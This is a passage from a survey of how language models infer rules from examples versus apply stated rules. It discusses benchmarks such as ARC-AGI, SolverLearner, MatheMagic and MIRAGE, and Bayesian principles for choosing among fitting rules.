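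Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, compared feedback with repetition on logic problems. Each problem describes several small "worlds", which are sets of objects that may have the properties P and Q and may stand in the relations R and S to one another. Some objects are marked, and the model has to write one formula that picks out exactly the marked objects in every world. The formula is in first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some", as in "x is P, and x stands in relation R to some object that is Q." The worlds are finite and fully described, so a program can evaluate any formula exactly.

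When a formula fails, the program tries to repair it. Suppose the model proposes "x is P", and this picks out all the marked objects but also two unmarked ones. If all the marked objects stand in relation R to something and the two unmarked ones don't, the program can add "and x stands in relation R to something". If the formula misses marked objects instead, the program can add an alternative beginning with "or". It keeps an edit only if the edit reduces the number of errors or simplifies the formula without adding errors. The next prompt contains the best formula so far and the objects it still gets wrong. The program calls the model at most six times per problem.

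In the control condition, the same model gets the original prompt up to six times, and a program picks the best formula. Both conditions benefit from this kind of selection, but only Hypothesis Frontier also benefits from feedback on the model's errors and repair of its formulas.

After each run, Batzoglou also tested the final formula on up to five new worlds, which played no part in the search. These are the results for five models on a set of 64 difficult problems:

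| Model | First attempt fits | Repeated prompt: fits | Hypothesis Frontier: fits | Repeated prompt: also right in new worlds | Hypothesis Frontier: also right in new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8% | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.5% | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
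| Kimi K2.7 Code | 7.8% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |

Hypothesis Frontier found a fitting formula more often in all nine of Batzoglou's comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points, and used fewer calls. Its advantage extended to hard problems. In a larger set of 300 problems, the first formula typically misclassified 32.1% of the objects in problems that only Hypothesis Frontier solved, compared with 6.1% in problems that both methods solved.

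The repairs reduced the errors in at least 83% of the failed formulas for every model examined, but removed all of them in fewer than 8%. They probably helped mainly by giving the model a better formula to continue from, although the experiment can't confirm this because it never tested feedback without repair.

The results were much worse in new worlds. GPT-5.6 Sol's formulas fitted 57 of the 64 problems but were right in the new worlds for only 21. Grok 4.5 did better in the new worlds with the repeated prompt. Many of the fitting formulas were long and made up of special cases, each suited to one of the given worlds. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 197 symbols, counting each operator and variable, even after a program had shortened them. Across the models, every formula no longer than the hidden one was right in all the new worlds, but at most 1.7% of those more than 25 symbols longer were.

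Wang and colleagues had found the opposite with ARC, where programs that fitted all the examples almost always gave the right answer for the new grid. One likely reason is that each ARC example fixes the colour of up to 900 cells, while each object in Batzoglou's worlds contributes a single yes or no, so a patchwork rule has to satisfy far more constraints in ARC.

Restricting the hypothesis class also helps. Batzoglou ran a conventional solver, with no language model, that first tried formulas in a few compact shapes chosen for these problems. On the set of 300 problems, it found fitting formulas for 59.7% and formulas that were also correct in the new worlds for 54.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro with Hypothesis Frontier fitted more problems (67.3%), but its formulas were correct in the new worlds for only 35.7%. The solver fitted only 28.1% of the 64 difficult problems.

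### More complex hidden functions

A checker can reject a wrong rule, but the model still has to propose the right one, which gets harder as the number of possible rules grows. Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) control that difficulty in *InductionBench*. The model sees pairs of strings and must infer the function that turns the first string in each pair into the second. The functions come from the lowest levels of a hierarchy that ranks string functions by the computing power they require.

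In the simplest class, each piece of output depends only on a short window of the input. For example, the rule "change b to a if the input letter before it is a" turns abb into aab. Other functions in the benchmark depend on earlier output instead. The rule "change b to a if the output letter before it is a" turns abb into aaa, because the first change triggers the second. Both rules turn ab into aa, so that pair would not distinguish them. The benchmark provides enough examples to identify the function within its class.

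The designers can make a problem harder by lengthening the window, enlarging the alphabet or adding rules. If a function writes one letter for each window, an alphabet of two letters and a window of two give four possible windows and 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Four letters and a window of four give 256 windows and 4²⁵⁶ functions, or about 10¹⁵⁴. No solver could test them all, so solvers have to use the structure of the examples to decide which functions to consider. Hua and colleagues found that even the most advanced models available in early 2025 struggled with the simplest class, and did worse as the functions became more complex.

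### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has become the best-known test of induction from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has at least two example pairs, usually about three, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each new grid. People wrote every puzzle by hand, each with its own rule, using only ideas that young children have, such as objects, shapes and counting.

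ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format and more complex rules. There is no formal hypothesis class, so nobody can prove that the examples identify the intended rule. The evidence that they do is human agreement, since at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Unlike the interactive ARC-AGI-3, discussed below, both tests are static, so the solver can't ask for more examples.

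The ARC Prize Foundation runs an annual contest on hidden puzzles. Entries must run without internet access on four modest graphics processors for at most twelve hours, which rules out the large commercial models. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set a target of 85% for 2026, the last year of the contest in this form. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed that target when the foundation announced the results on 4 December 2026. The best entry, which Yi-Chia Chen submitted under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25%.

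### Language models, search and test-time training

NVARC, the 2025 winner, used a language model of about four billion parameters to read the grids as text and write the answer grid directly, without stating rules and checking them. Its success depended on test-time training, in which the system adjusts the model's parameters separately for each puzzle before answering. A common method is to hide one example pair and train the model to predict it from the others, with rotated and recoloured copies as extra training data. Chollet and colleagues regard test-time training as another kind of refinement loop, in which the adjusted parameters take the place of a written program.

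Writing programs for ARC-AGI-2 initially worked badly. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports that three months of attempts ended with a score of 1.67%. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, reports switching from Python to plain English because many of the new rules produced unwieldy, brittle code. Berman's system refines the English instructions over several generations, much as the earlier one refined programs. But a language model has to check the instructions by applying them to the examples, so the check is only as reliable as that model. Qiu and colleagues had found that GPT-4 was seriously weak at applying rules to examples.

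Refinement also improved commercial models, which the contest excludes. Chollet and colleagues report that a system by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In February 2026, the system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reached 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle by generating many candidate answers and then judging between them.

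Faisal does not describe the methods of the four teams that passed the target in 2026, but papers by entrants show how some high-scoring systems worked. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) tried both approaches under the contest's limits. With further training and better scheduling, NVARC's model averaged 33.06%. Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model, rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of changes to how they ran it. One change was to have the model write a Python program after each answer and test it on the examples. Their best result, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another reasoning model, with a tool for checking programs.

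Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, also started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard (a separate private set of puzzles decides the prizes). Several copies of the model independently write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a further stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This is essentially the 2023 procedure, except that the model now chooses what to test and when to revise. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, including how the model was compressed and trained, so the 30-point lead over Nguyen and Trinh does not measure how much the checking contributed.

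Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for short rules without a neural network. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, well above either system's own score, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles. The combined score is still far below Frieder's result, so among systems whose workings are public, the highest scores depend on a capable language model to propose the rules.

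The hidden puzzles protect the test against memorized answers, but a model can still have learned a lot about puzzles of this type. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models' performance depends on how well their training data cover a domain, and they call this a new form of benchmark contamination. On that view, a score above 85% shows that a system can find unfamiliar rules in a familiar format, but a separate test is needed to show whether it can also find them in an unfamiliar format.

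## Comparing the two on the same task

A model might score 90% on syllogisms and 20% on grid puzzles just because the puzzles are harder. To find out whether models have more trouble with induction or deduction, researchers need to ask the same questions twice, once with the rule stated and once with only examples. Two studies did this and reached opposite conclusions. Deduction looked harder for models in SolverLearner (2024), while induction looked harder in MatheMagic (2025). Much of the disagreement comes from how each study set up the comparison.

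### SolverLearner

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in their versions of November 2023, on four families of tasks:

- Arithmetic: add two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 10, 11 or 16.
- Word order: find the subject, verb and object in sentences such as "shirts sue hates", where the object comes first.
- Directions: give the coordinates of three objects in a room where, for example, north and south have changed places.
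- Ciphers: decode words in Morse code, in a Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places) or in a cipher that puts the letters into alphabetical order.

In the deductive setting, the model received the rule without examples and worked out each answer itself. In the inductive setting, it received eight examples and wrote the rule, usually as a Python function that an interpreter ran on the test questions. GPT-4's rules gave the right answer to every question in all four families. When given the rule, GPT-4 still got every word-order question right, but it scored only 55% to 82% in the unfamiliar bases and 0% on the Caesar cipher. Cheng and colleagues concluded that deduction is harder for language models than induction.

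They also tried the more usual inductive format, in which the model sees eight examples and answers a new question directly, and they repeated the experiments with Claude 3 Sonnet. These are the results for arithmetic:

| Model and condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rule stated | 60.0% | 69.7% | 99.9% | 55.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4, examples, answers directly | 25.5% | 26.8% | 54.5% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
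| GPT-4, examples, Python runs its function | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, rule stated | 71.0% | 18.5% | 99.6% | 33.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples, answers directly | 26.9% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 10.5% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples, Python runs its function | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |

### Who runs the rule

In the main comparison's inductive setting, the model writes a function based on examples and an interpreter runs it. In the deductive setting, the model is given the rule and must apply it without an interpreter. A correct function gives the right result every time, while a model applying a rule itself can make a mistake on any sum. When GPT-4 had no interpreter in either setting, it did worse with examples than with the rule in every base.

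Models do have trouble applying rules, though. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 code that worked perfectly in Python and asked it to apply the code itself. It got 39.8% of the sums right in base 8 and 19.6% in base 9. Qiu and colleagues had found a similar gap when GPT-4 applied its own rules.

The possible rules in the inductive tasks were also unusually easy to narrow down. Cheng and colleagues chose tasks for which only one function fits the examples, and in the arithmetic prompt they told the model that the unknown rule was a number base. They acknowledge that without such a limit the search would become overwhelming. Even with that help, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote functions that failed on every sum in bases 8 and 9, so the claim of near-perfect induction holds for GPT-4 but not for all the models they tried.

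Some of the low deductive scores may have little to do with deduction. On the direction tasks with ordinary compass points, GPT-4 scored 11.9% when given only the rule, but 100% when given eight examples and no rule. The task is to give the coordinates of objects in a room 500 units wide, with the reader in the middle. The rule-only prompt leaves out that the coordinates start from a corner and that the objects stand against the walls, both of which are clear from an example. GPT-4 probably failed because it lacked these conventions, not because it couldn't apply the rule.

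The three conditions also let us check whether a direct answer really consists of finding a rule and then applying it. If it does, and a wrong rule never gives a right answer by luck, then

P(right answer) = P(finds the rule) × P(applies it correctly)

For GPT-4 in base 8, this predicts 1.00 × 0.60, or 60%, but only 25.5% of its direct answers were right. For the Caesar cipher, it predicts 0%, but GPT-4 scored 58.3%. The prompt may have caused the 0% by naming the cipher without giving the size of the shift, but GPT-4's score also fell from 58.3% to 6.0% when the rule was added to the eight examples. So GPT-4 does not seem to have produced its direct answers by finding the rule it could write as code and then applying it as it would a stated rule.

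Cheng and colleagues ask only which step accounts for more of the shortfall from a perfect score, and they avoid calling this a direct comparison of the two abilities. They left out chain-of-thought prompting, which might have helped with the arithmetic.

### MatheMagic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) has the model produce the final answer in both settings. It takes simple calculations such as 15+4 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and changes the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. The table shows how each change affects 123+10, normally 133.

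| Altered rule | Example | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap operators | + means × | 1230 |
| Swap two digits, in the question and the result | 1 and 2 change places | 133 |
| Reverse the digits, in the question and the result | 321+1=322 | 223 |
| Rotate the digits, in the question and the result | 312+1=313 | 331 |
| Add a constant | add 5 | 138 |
| Negate the result | change the sign | −133 |
| Take a remainder | divide by 11 | 1 |
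| Replace the first number with a cosine | cos 60° + 10 | 10.5 |
| Write the result in another base | base 8 | 205 |

A random seed selects the calculations and the details, such as which constant to add. O'Brien and colleagues used five seeds with 405 questions each, and gave the models between 0 and 512 examples. In the deductive setting, the prompt also contained a sentence describing the rule. They instructed all the models to reason step by step before answering.

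| Model | No rule, no examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | Rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.3% | 71.4% |

The scores start near 20% because the new answer equals the ordinary one in 400 of the 2,025 questions, as it does for the swapped digits in the table. Without those questions, no model scores above 0.4% when it has neither rule nor examples, and Qwen2.5 72B's score with 512 examples drops to 44.1%.

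GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models scored higher when given one sentence stating the rule than when given 512 examples. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with the 512 examples, but with only eight it scored ten points lower than with the rule alone, and with 64 the two scores were equal.

GPT-5's small advantage with 512 examples doesn't necessarily mean that it is worse at deduction than induction, because examples can settle details that a one-sentence hint leaves open. The hint for the last rule in the table is that the numeral system changed to base 8. A reader could reasonably assume that the numbers in the question are also in base 8, but the benchmark converts only the result.

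A fairer comparison gives both prompts the same 512 examples and adds the rule to only one of them. O'Brien and colleagues report that adding the rule raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy from 30.7% to 99.6% for the cosine rule and from 24.9% to 85.3% for reversed digits. In both cases, the model could apply a rule that it had failed to infer from the examples.

Changing the base was an exception. Qwen2.5 72B scored 36.0% when given only the examples and only 43.6% when also given the rule, so most of its difficulty was in doing the conversion. This fits what Wu and colleagues had found about stated rules in unfamiliar bases. It also helps explain why deduction looked so weak in SolverLearner, where one of the four families of tasks used number bases.

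Stating the rule even reduced accuracy when the rule was to rotate digits. In that task, 65% of the answers are the same as in ordinary arithmetic, so a model can score well by ignoring the examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model told of a new rule may expect answers to change and so alter answers that should have stayed the same.

### Other rules that fit, and what the errors show

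With few examples, a model may find a rule that fits them but differs from the intended one, such as "ordinary sum plus 22" for the base-8 sum discussed earlier. A grader may then mark a reasonable answer wrong.

To measure how often this happened, O'Brien and colleagues built a verifier for answers that didn't match the intended rule. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, converts the explanation given with the answer into a Python function. If the function reproduces every example and the original answer, the answer counts as valid. Counting these answers raised GPT-5's accuracy by as much as 59 points with one example. With 16 or more examples, it made almost no difference, so alternative rules cannot explain the gap in accuracy between giving the model 512 examples and stating the rule.

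The researchers checked 100 of these translations by hand and judged 96 faithful. But often the original explanation contained no clear rule, only a guess by analogy with a nearby example. In those cases, the researchers counted a translation as faithful if it reproduced the model's answer.

They then used the same functions to find out which step had failed, checking for each wrong answer whether the model had applied its own rule correctly and whether that rule was right. With 512 examples, GPT-5 scored 99.2% for applying its rule correctly and 0.0% for having the right rule, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 91.2% and 0.6%. They concluded that induction is harder than deduction.

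These percentages come only from wrong answers, which makes induction look far worse than it is. For example, a model might find the right rule 90% of the time, apply whatever rule it has correctly 98% of the time, and never get a right answer from a wrong rule. It would answer 11.8% of questions wrongly, 10% because it had the wrong rule and 1.8% because it misapplied the right one. Only 15% of the wrong answers (1.8/11.8) would come from the right rule, so induction would score 15% even though the model finds the right rule 90% of the time. Meanwhile, 83% of the wrong answers (9.8/11.8) would follow correctly from the model's own rule.

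The analysis traces these models' remaining errors mostly to wrong rules, but it doesn't measure how often a model succeeds at either step. The scores for applying the rule may also be too high, since a translator that turns a vague guess into a function can make the function return the guess.

### Familiar symbols

In altered arithmetic, a model must both find a new rule and set aside an old one. O'Brien and colleagues separated these two demands by replacing the operators with letters. The model would see 5 A 4 = 20 and have to work out what A means, instead of seeing 5+4=20 and having to conclude that + now means ×.

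With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4% when the operators were letters and 28.8% when they were familiar signs with new meanings. With 512 examples, it scored 99.6% with letters and 44.5% with familiar signs. The candidate meanings are the same in both versions, so the poor scores on swapped operators reflect interference from the signs' usual meanings much more than an inability to infer a rule from examples. The control covers only this rule, which is among the simplest, so reversed digits might be hard to discover even in an unfamiliar notation.

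O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether models ignore strange sums as noise, using prompts in which every example followed a different rule. Given 64 such examples, Qwen2.5 14B used ordinary arithmetic in 44.5% of the questions where that gives a wrong answer. When all the examples followed one rule, the share fell to 14.5%. The model's answers therefore depended on how consistent the examples were, even when it failed to find the rule.

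### Training on altered arithmetic

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on prompts with eight examples each, using 2,500 prompts for each altered rule, and compared the result with the standard Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Accuracy rose by up to 60.6 points on the training prompts. On new prompts, the gains were much smaller except for negation, which improved by 55.1 points, more than it had on the training prompts. For swapped digits, accuracy on new prompts fell by 21.4 points.

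When they trained on eight of the rules and tested on the ninth, accuracy rose by 31.3 points for negation and 0.4 points for remainders, and fell by 25.5 points for swapped digits. They take this as evidence that the model had memorized patterns instead of learning how to infer rules. The comparison is imperfect because they fine-tuned the base model but compared it with a model that had general instruction training, and this difference could explain some of the losses. The experiment also covers only one small model and one training method.

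### Right answers without the right rule

If models answered from examples by finding a rule and applying it, the ones that answer well should also be able to state the rule. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, tested this with 40 linear functions, such as f(x) = 20x − 13. They showed the model five pairs, among them (9, 167) and (4, 67), and asked for the output for a new input, here 15. (They call answering directly from examples induction and stating the rule abduction.)

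GPT-4-turbo answered about 30% of these questions correctly from the examples alone, and 96% when the prompt also contained the true function. When it stated the function itself, it was often right or close, and using those statements improved its answers, so the weak point here was answering without first writing the function down.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, there was almost no correlation (0.0013) between stating the correct function for a set of examples and answering the question about them correctly. The model sometimes gave the right output with a wrong function, and sometimes gave a wrong output with the right function.

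Giving a model the correct rule didn't always help either. In an invented language where "lug" means blue and "bluf" means repeat the previous action, GPT-4-turbo did better with its own account of the vocabulary, which contained errors, than with the correct one. Models did poorly at both inferring and using rules when translating to and from Kalamang, a real language with fewer than 200 speakers. Most gained little from a word list and a summary of the grammar, and in most cases their own guesses at the vocabulary were right only 10% to 20% of the time.

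*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison on a larger scale. Each problem shows five lists and their versions transformed by a hidden rule, such as one that turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C]. The model must state the rule in one test and transform a new list in another. The table gives results for lists of three numbers.

| Model | States the rule | Answers a new case |
|---|---|---|
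| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 30% |

The same gap appeared in most of the other versions, which used trading stories, code or strings of letters, but it vanished or reversed in a few cases with longer lists. To check that the models weren't just guessing the answers to new cases, Li and colleagues corrupted one of three examples. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tests, so it was using the examples in both.

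Even with that check, stating the rule is a more demanding test than transforming a list. A stated rule has to be right for every list, but a model can transform a single list correctly with a partly wrong rule. Some of the gap in the table would therefore exist even if the models always used a rule.

Two further experiments suggest that another factor was involved. When GPT-4o had to state a rule and then apply it to answer, its accuracy on new cases fell from 76% to 56%, while its success rate at stating rules stayed at 46%. Applying the stated rule therefore worked less well than whatever the model had done before.

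Li and colleagues also varied how closely the examples resembled the new case. For lists of five numbers, GPT-4o got 66% right when the examples were random, 84% when every number in every example was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list, and 49% when every number was more than 1 away. Someone who had worked out the rule would not need close examples, which tend to reveal less about the rule because they are alike. But if the prompt contains [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], a small adjustment is enough to guess that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7].

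### Stating a rule and acting on it

Liu et al. and Li et al. tested models from 2024 or earlier. Zheng, Misra et al. (2026) tested more recent ones in HERO'S JOURNEY, a text-based adventure game. The model reads accounts of past adventures and must work out, for example, which weapon defeats which guardian. In one task, the weapon size needed is the sum of a number for the guardian's class and a number for its role. If ranger counts as 2 and berserker as 1, defeating a guardian that is both requires a weapon of size 3. The accounts cover six of the nine combinations of class and role, chosen to be enough to work out the rule, and the model then faces guardians with the other three.

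There are eight tasks. In four of them the rule determines an item, and in the other four it determines extra steps or their order. Each model gets two scores from 0 to 1. To score the stated rule, a language model compares it with the true one. The score for acting depends on how quickly the model succeeds, because anyone could eventually win by trying every item. If there are n possible items and the right one comes on attempt t, the efficiency is

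(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With five weapon sizes, success on the first attempt gives an efficiency of 1, on the third 0.17 and on the fifth 0. The final score is the share of tasks completed multiplied by the average efficiency.

These are the scores for acting and then for stating the rule on four of the tasks:

| Hidden rule | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
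| Class sets the weapon's size, role its colour | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Class sets the size, but one role overrides it | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 1.00 |
| Class decides whether role sets size or colour | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Class sets an extra action, role when to do it | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

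A model can be better at acting on a rule than at identifying it, or the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Flash did fairly well on the override task without stating the rule, while GPT-OSS-120B partly understood the rule about extra actions but almost never acted on it efficiently. Across all models and tasks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for humans, though the human data come from only seven people.

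Some of the models' success without a rule may come from copying items in the accounts. On the third task in the table, models did best when the prompt contained only part of the evidence, and their scores tracked the chance of winning by picking a random item from the accounts. On several other tasks, performance rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring it.

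Zheng, Misra and colleagues also tested how having to act affected performance. They asked two of the models to name the right item or procedure without playing the game. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy at naming was 9.6 points higher than its game score on the item tasks and 26.8 points higher on the procedure tasks. Partial credit for later attempts can only raise the game score above the first-attempt success rate, so the model must have made mistakes while playing. Qwen3.5-27B scored 11.1 points higher in the game than when naming the procedure, but in the game it could try again.

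Replies in these experiments were limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the models were not the strongest of 2026. Replacing the names of classes and roles with nonsense syllables made little difference, unlike the letters in MatheMagic. This is probably because the training data doesn't establish which sword defeats a ranger, whereas it contains a great many examples of the plus sign used in one way.

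### When stating the rule helps

Models can answer without a correct rule, so asking them to write one down first may help or hurt. *LOGIDYNAMICS* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on analogy problems. Averaged across models, stating a pattern first raised accuracy from 31.5% to 43.2% on hard multiple-choice questions and from 51.5% to 59.7% on easy ones.

The answer format could reverse the effect. On puzzles where symbols change in a pattern across the rows of a grid, stating the pattern raised accuracy from 28.6% to 37.7% with multiple choice, but lowered it from 19.2% to 11.3% when the model had to write the missing symbol. A rough rule can be enough to pick the best of several options, but writing the answer requires applying a precise rule without mistakes.

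### What decides the answer

In SolverLearner, deduction came out harder than induction mainly because Python ran the rules the model inferred, while the model had to apply the stated rules itself. Several tasks also favoured induction because their rules were easy to narrow down and GPT-4 carried out the procedures badly. MatheMagic favoured deduction because the model did the calculation in both settings, most of the rules were easy to apply once known, and the familiar signs made them hard to discover. The results also depended on the number of examples and the model. GPT-5 did worse with eight examples than with the stated rule but slightly better with 512, while GPT-4o-mini did far worse even with 512.

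A balanced test would use an interpreter to run the model's code for both deduction and induction. For deduction, the model would turn a stated rule into code, and for induction, it would have to infer the rule first. The 2023 ARC experiment by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, came close to this, because a program ran GPT-4's code whether GPT-4 or a person had described the rule. GPT-4 solved 50% more puzzles with the human descriptions, so having to find the rule clearly hurt its performance, but it still failed to solve most of the puzzles with those descriptions.

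## Choosing among rules that fit the same observations

Suppose a computer program prints the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64, and all we know is that it picks whole numbers up to 100 that follow some rule. The rule might be "powers of two, starting from 2", "even numbers" or "numbers below 70". In MatheMagic, O'Brien and colleagues' check for alternative rules accepted any rule that reproduced the examples, but these three rules allow different next numbers. The second and third allow 10, only the third allows 7, and the first allows neither. To predict the program's output, we have to choose one rule or weigh them against each other.

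The two main reasons to prefer one fitting rule to another are that it is simpler and that it predicts the data more tightly. In Bayes' rule, simplicity usually enters through the prior and tightness through the likelihood.

### Simplicity

The preference for simpler hypotheses is called Ockham's (or Occam's) razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. It counts against rules with arbitrary exceptions, such as "even numbers except 38 and 90".

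One argument for it comes from statistical learning theory. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in at least 10% of cases. The chance that it still fits 50 randomly chosen examples is at most

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

If we consider only ten rules, the chance that at least one such bad rule fits all 50 examples is no more than about 5%, but among a million rules, a bad one may well fit by luck. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so considering only rules with short descriptions lowers the risk of being misled.

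This argument doesn't assume that the true rule is simple. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes Sterkenburg's 2025 defence of the razor, which stresses the same point, but objects that "simplicity" is vague and that its relevance to science in general is obscure.

A rule's simplicity also depends on how we write it down. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of an equation that is simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Similarly, "numbers ending in 0" is a short rule in base 10, but in base 8 the numbers ten, twenty and thirty end in 2, 4 and 6.

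### The size principle

Tightness is easier to define. Let h be a rule and |h| the number of cases that fit it. If the program draws n examples at random from those cases, and each draw is independent, the likelihood of the examples is

(1/|h|)ⁿ

If any example breaks the rule, the likelihood is 0. This formula, called the size principle, favours the smallest set that contains all the examples.

Six powers of two lie between 2 and 100 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), compared with 50 even numbers. The advantage of the smaller set grows with each example:

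| Examples so far | Likelihood under "powers of two" | Likelihood under "even numbers" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/50 | 8.3 |
| 2, 8 | 1/36 | 1/2,500 | 69 |
| 2, 8, 16 | 1/216 | 1/125,000 | 579 |
| 2, 8, 16, 64 | 1/1,296 | 1/6,250,000 | 4,823 |

The last ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. If the program were drawing from all the even numbers, it would be a suspicious coincidence for the first four to be powers of two.

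The prior still matters, especially at the start. Suppose the only candidates are "even numbers" and "powers of two", and we initially think "even numbers" is ten times as probable. After the first example, the odds are 10 to 8.3 in favour of "even numbers", so the probability that 10 also fits the rule is about 55%. After all four examples, the odds are about 482 to 1 in favour of "powers of two", and the probability that 10 fits falls to 0.2%.

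The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If we had chosen the four numbers ourselves and the program had only confirmed that each one fits, both rules would have a likelihood of 1, and the examples would not favour either. The same is true of the base-8 sums discussed earlier, where the test designers chose which numbers to add.

Choosing by tightness alone can also select a rule that is too narrow. The rule "2, 8, 16 or 64" covers only four numbers, so its likelihood is (1/4)⁴, about five times that of "powers of two". But it only lists the examples, so it excludes every new number. To reject it, we need a prior that makes arbitrary lists improbable.

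The same reasoning applies to equations with adjustable parameters. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains, a flexible model can fit many possible datasets, so it spreads its probability over all of them and may give little to the one that occurred. In such cases the likelihood itself favours the simpler model.

### Suspicious coincidences in language models

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used a "number game" like the one above to study how people generalize. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tests five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on this game. Each prompt listed up to four numbers that a program had produced and asked whether the program would also produce another particular number. For each of 146 sets of examples, the researchers checked which rule consistent with the examples best matched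 the model's yes-or-no answers. If a model follows the size principle, its answers should match the smallest rule more closely as it sees more examples.

People's answers, from an earlier study, showed this pattern, but the models' mostly did not. The models' answers were often no closer to the smallest rule than random answers were. Llama 3 8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. A lack of relevant knowledge doesn't explain its results, since it almost always answered correctly when asked directly whether a number was even, prime or a power of two.

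GPT-4o matched people's preference for the smallest rule almost exactly once the prompt listed the properties of each number, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. The other models improved less consistently. GPT-4o's results were similar in a second version of the game that used cities instead of numbers, though there were no human answers to compare. The listed properties gave the model a short list of candidate rules, so GPT-4o could narrow down the candidates when the prompt supplied them, but did not do so reliably when it also had to generate them.

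Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, an early reasoning model. After a single example, such as 10, people also accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5, while o1-mini accepted almost nothing besides 10. To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn compared both sets of answers with several versions of a Bayesian learner. The hypotheses it considered included mathematical rules and every interval of numbers, even those containing only one number. The table shows how far each version's predictions were from the answers, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

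| Version of the Bayesian learner | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the prior and maximizes likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version without a prior matched o1-mini best and people worst. If the only example is 10, the candidate with the highest likelihood is the set containing just 10, for the same reason that "2, 8, 16 or 64" has a higher likelihood than "powers of two". o1-mini's caution therefore looks like a preference for narrow rules without a prior, although a good match doesn't prove that it computes anything similar. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the standard Bayesian learner as people were.

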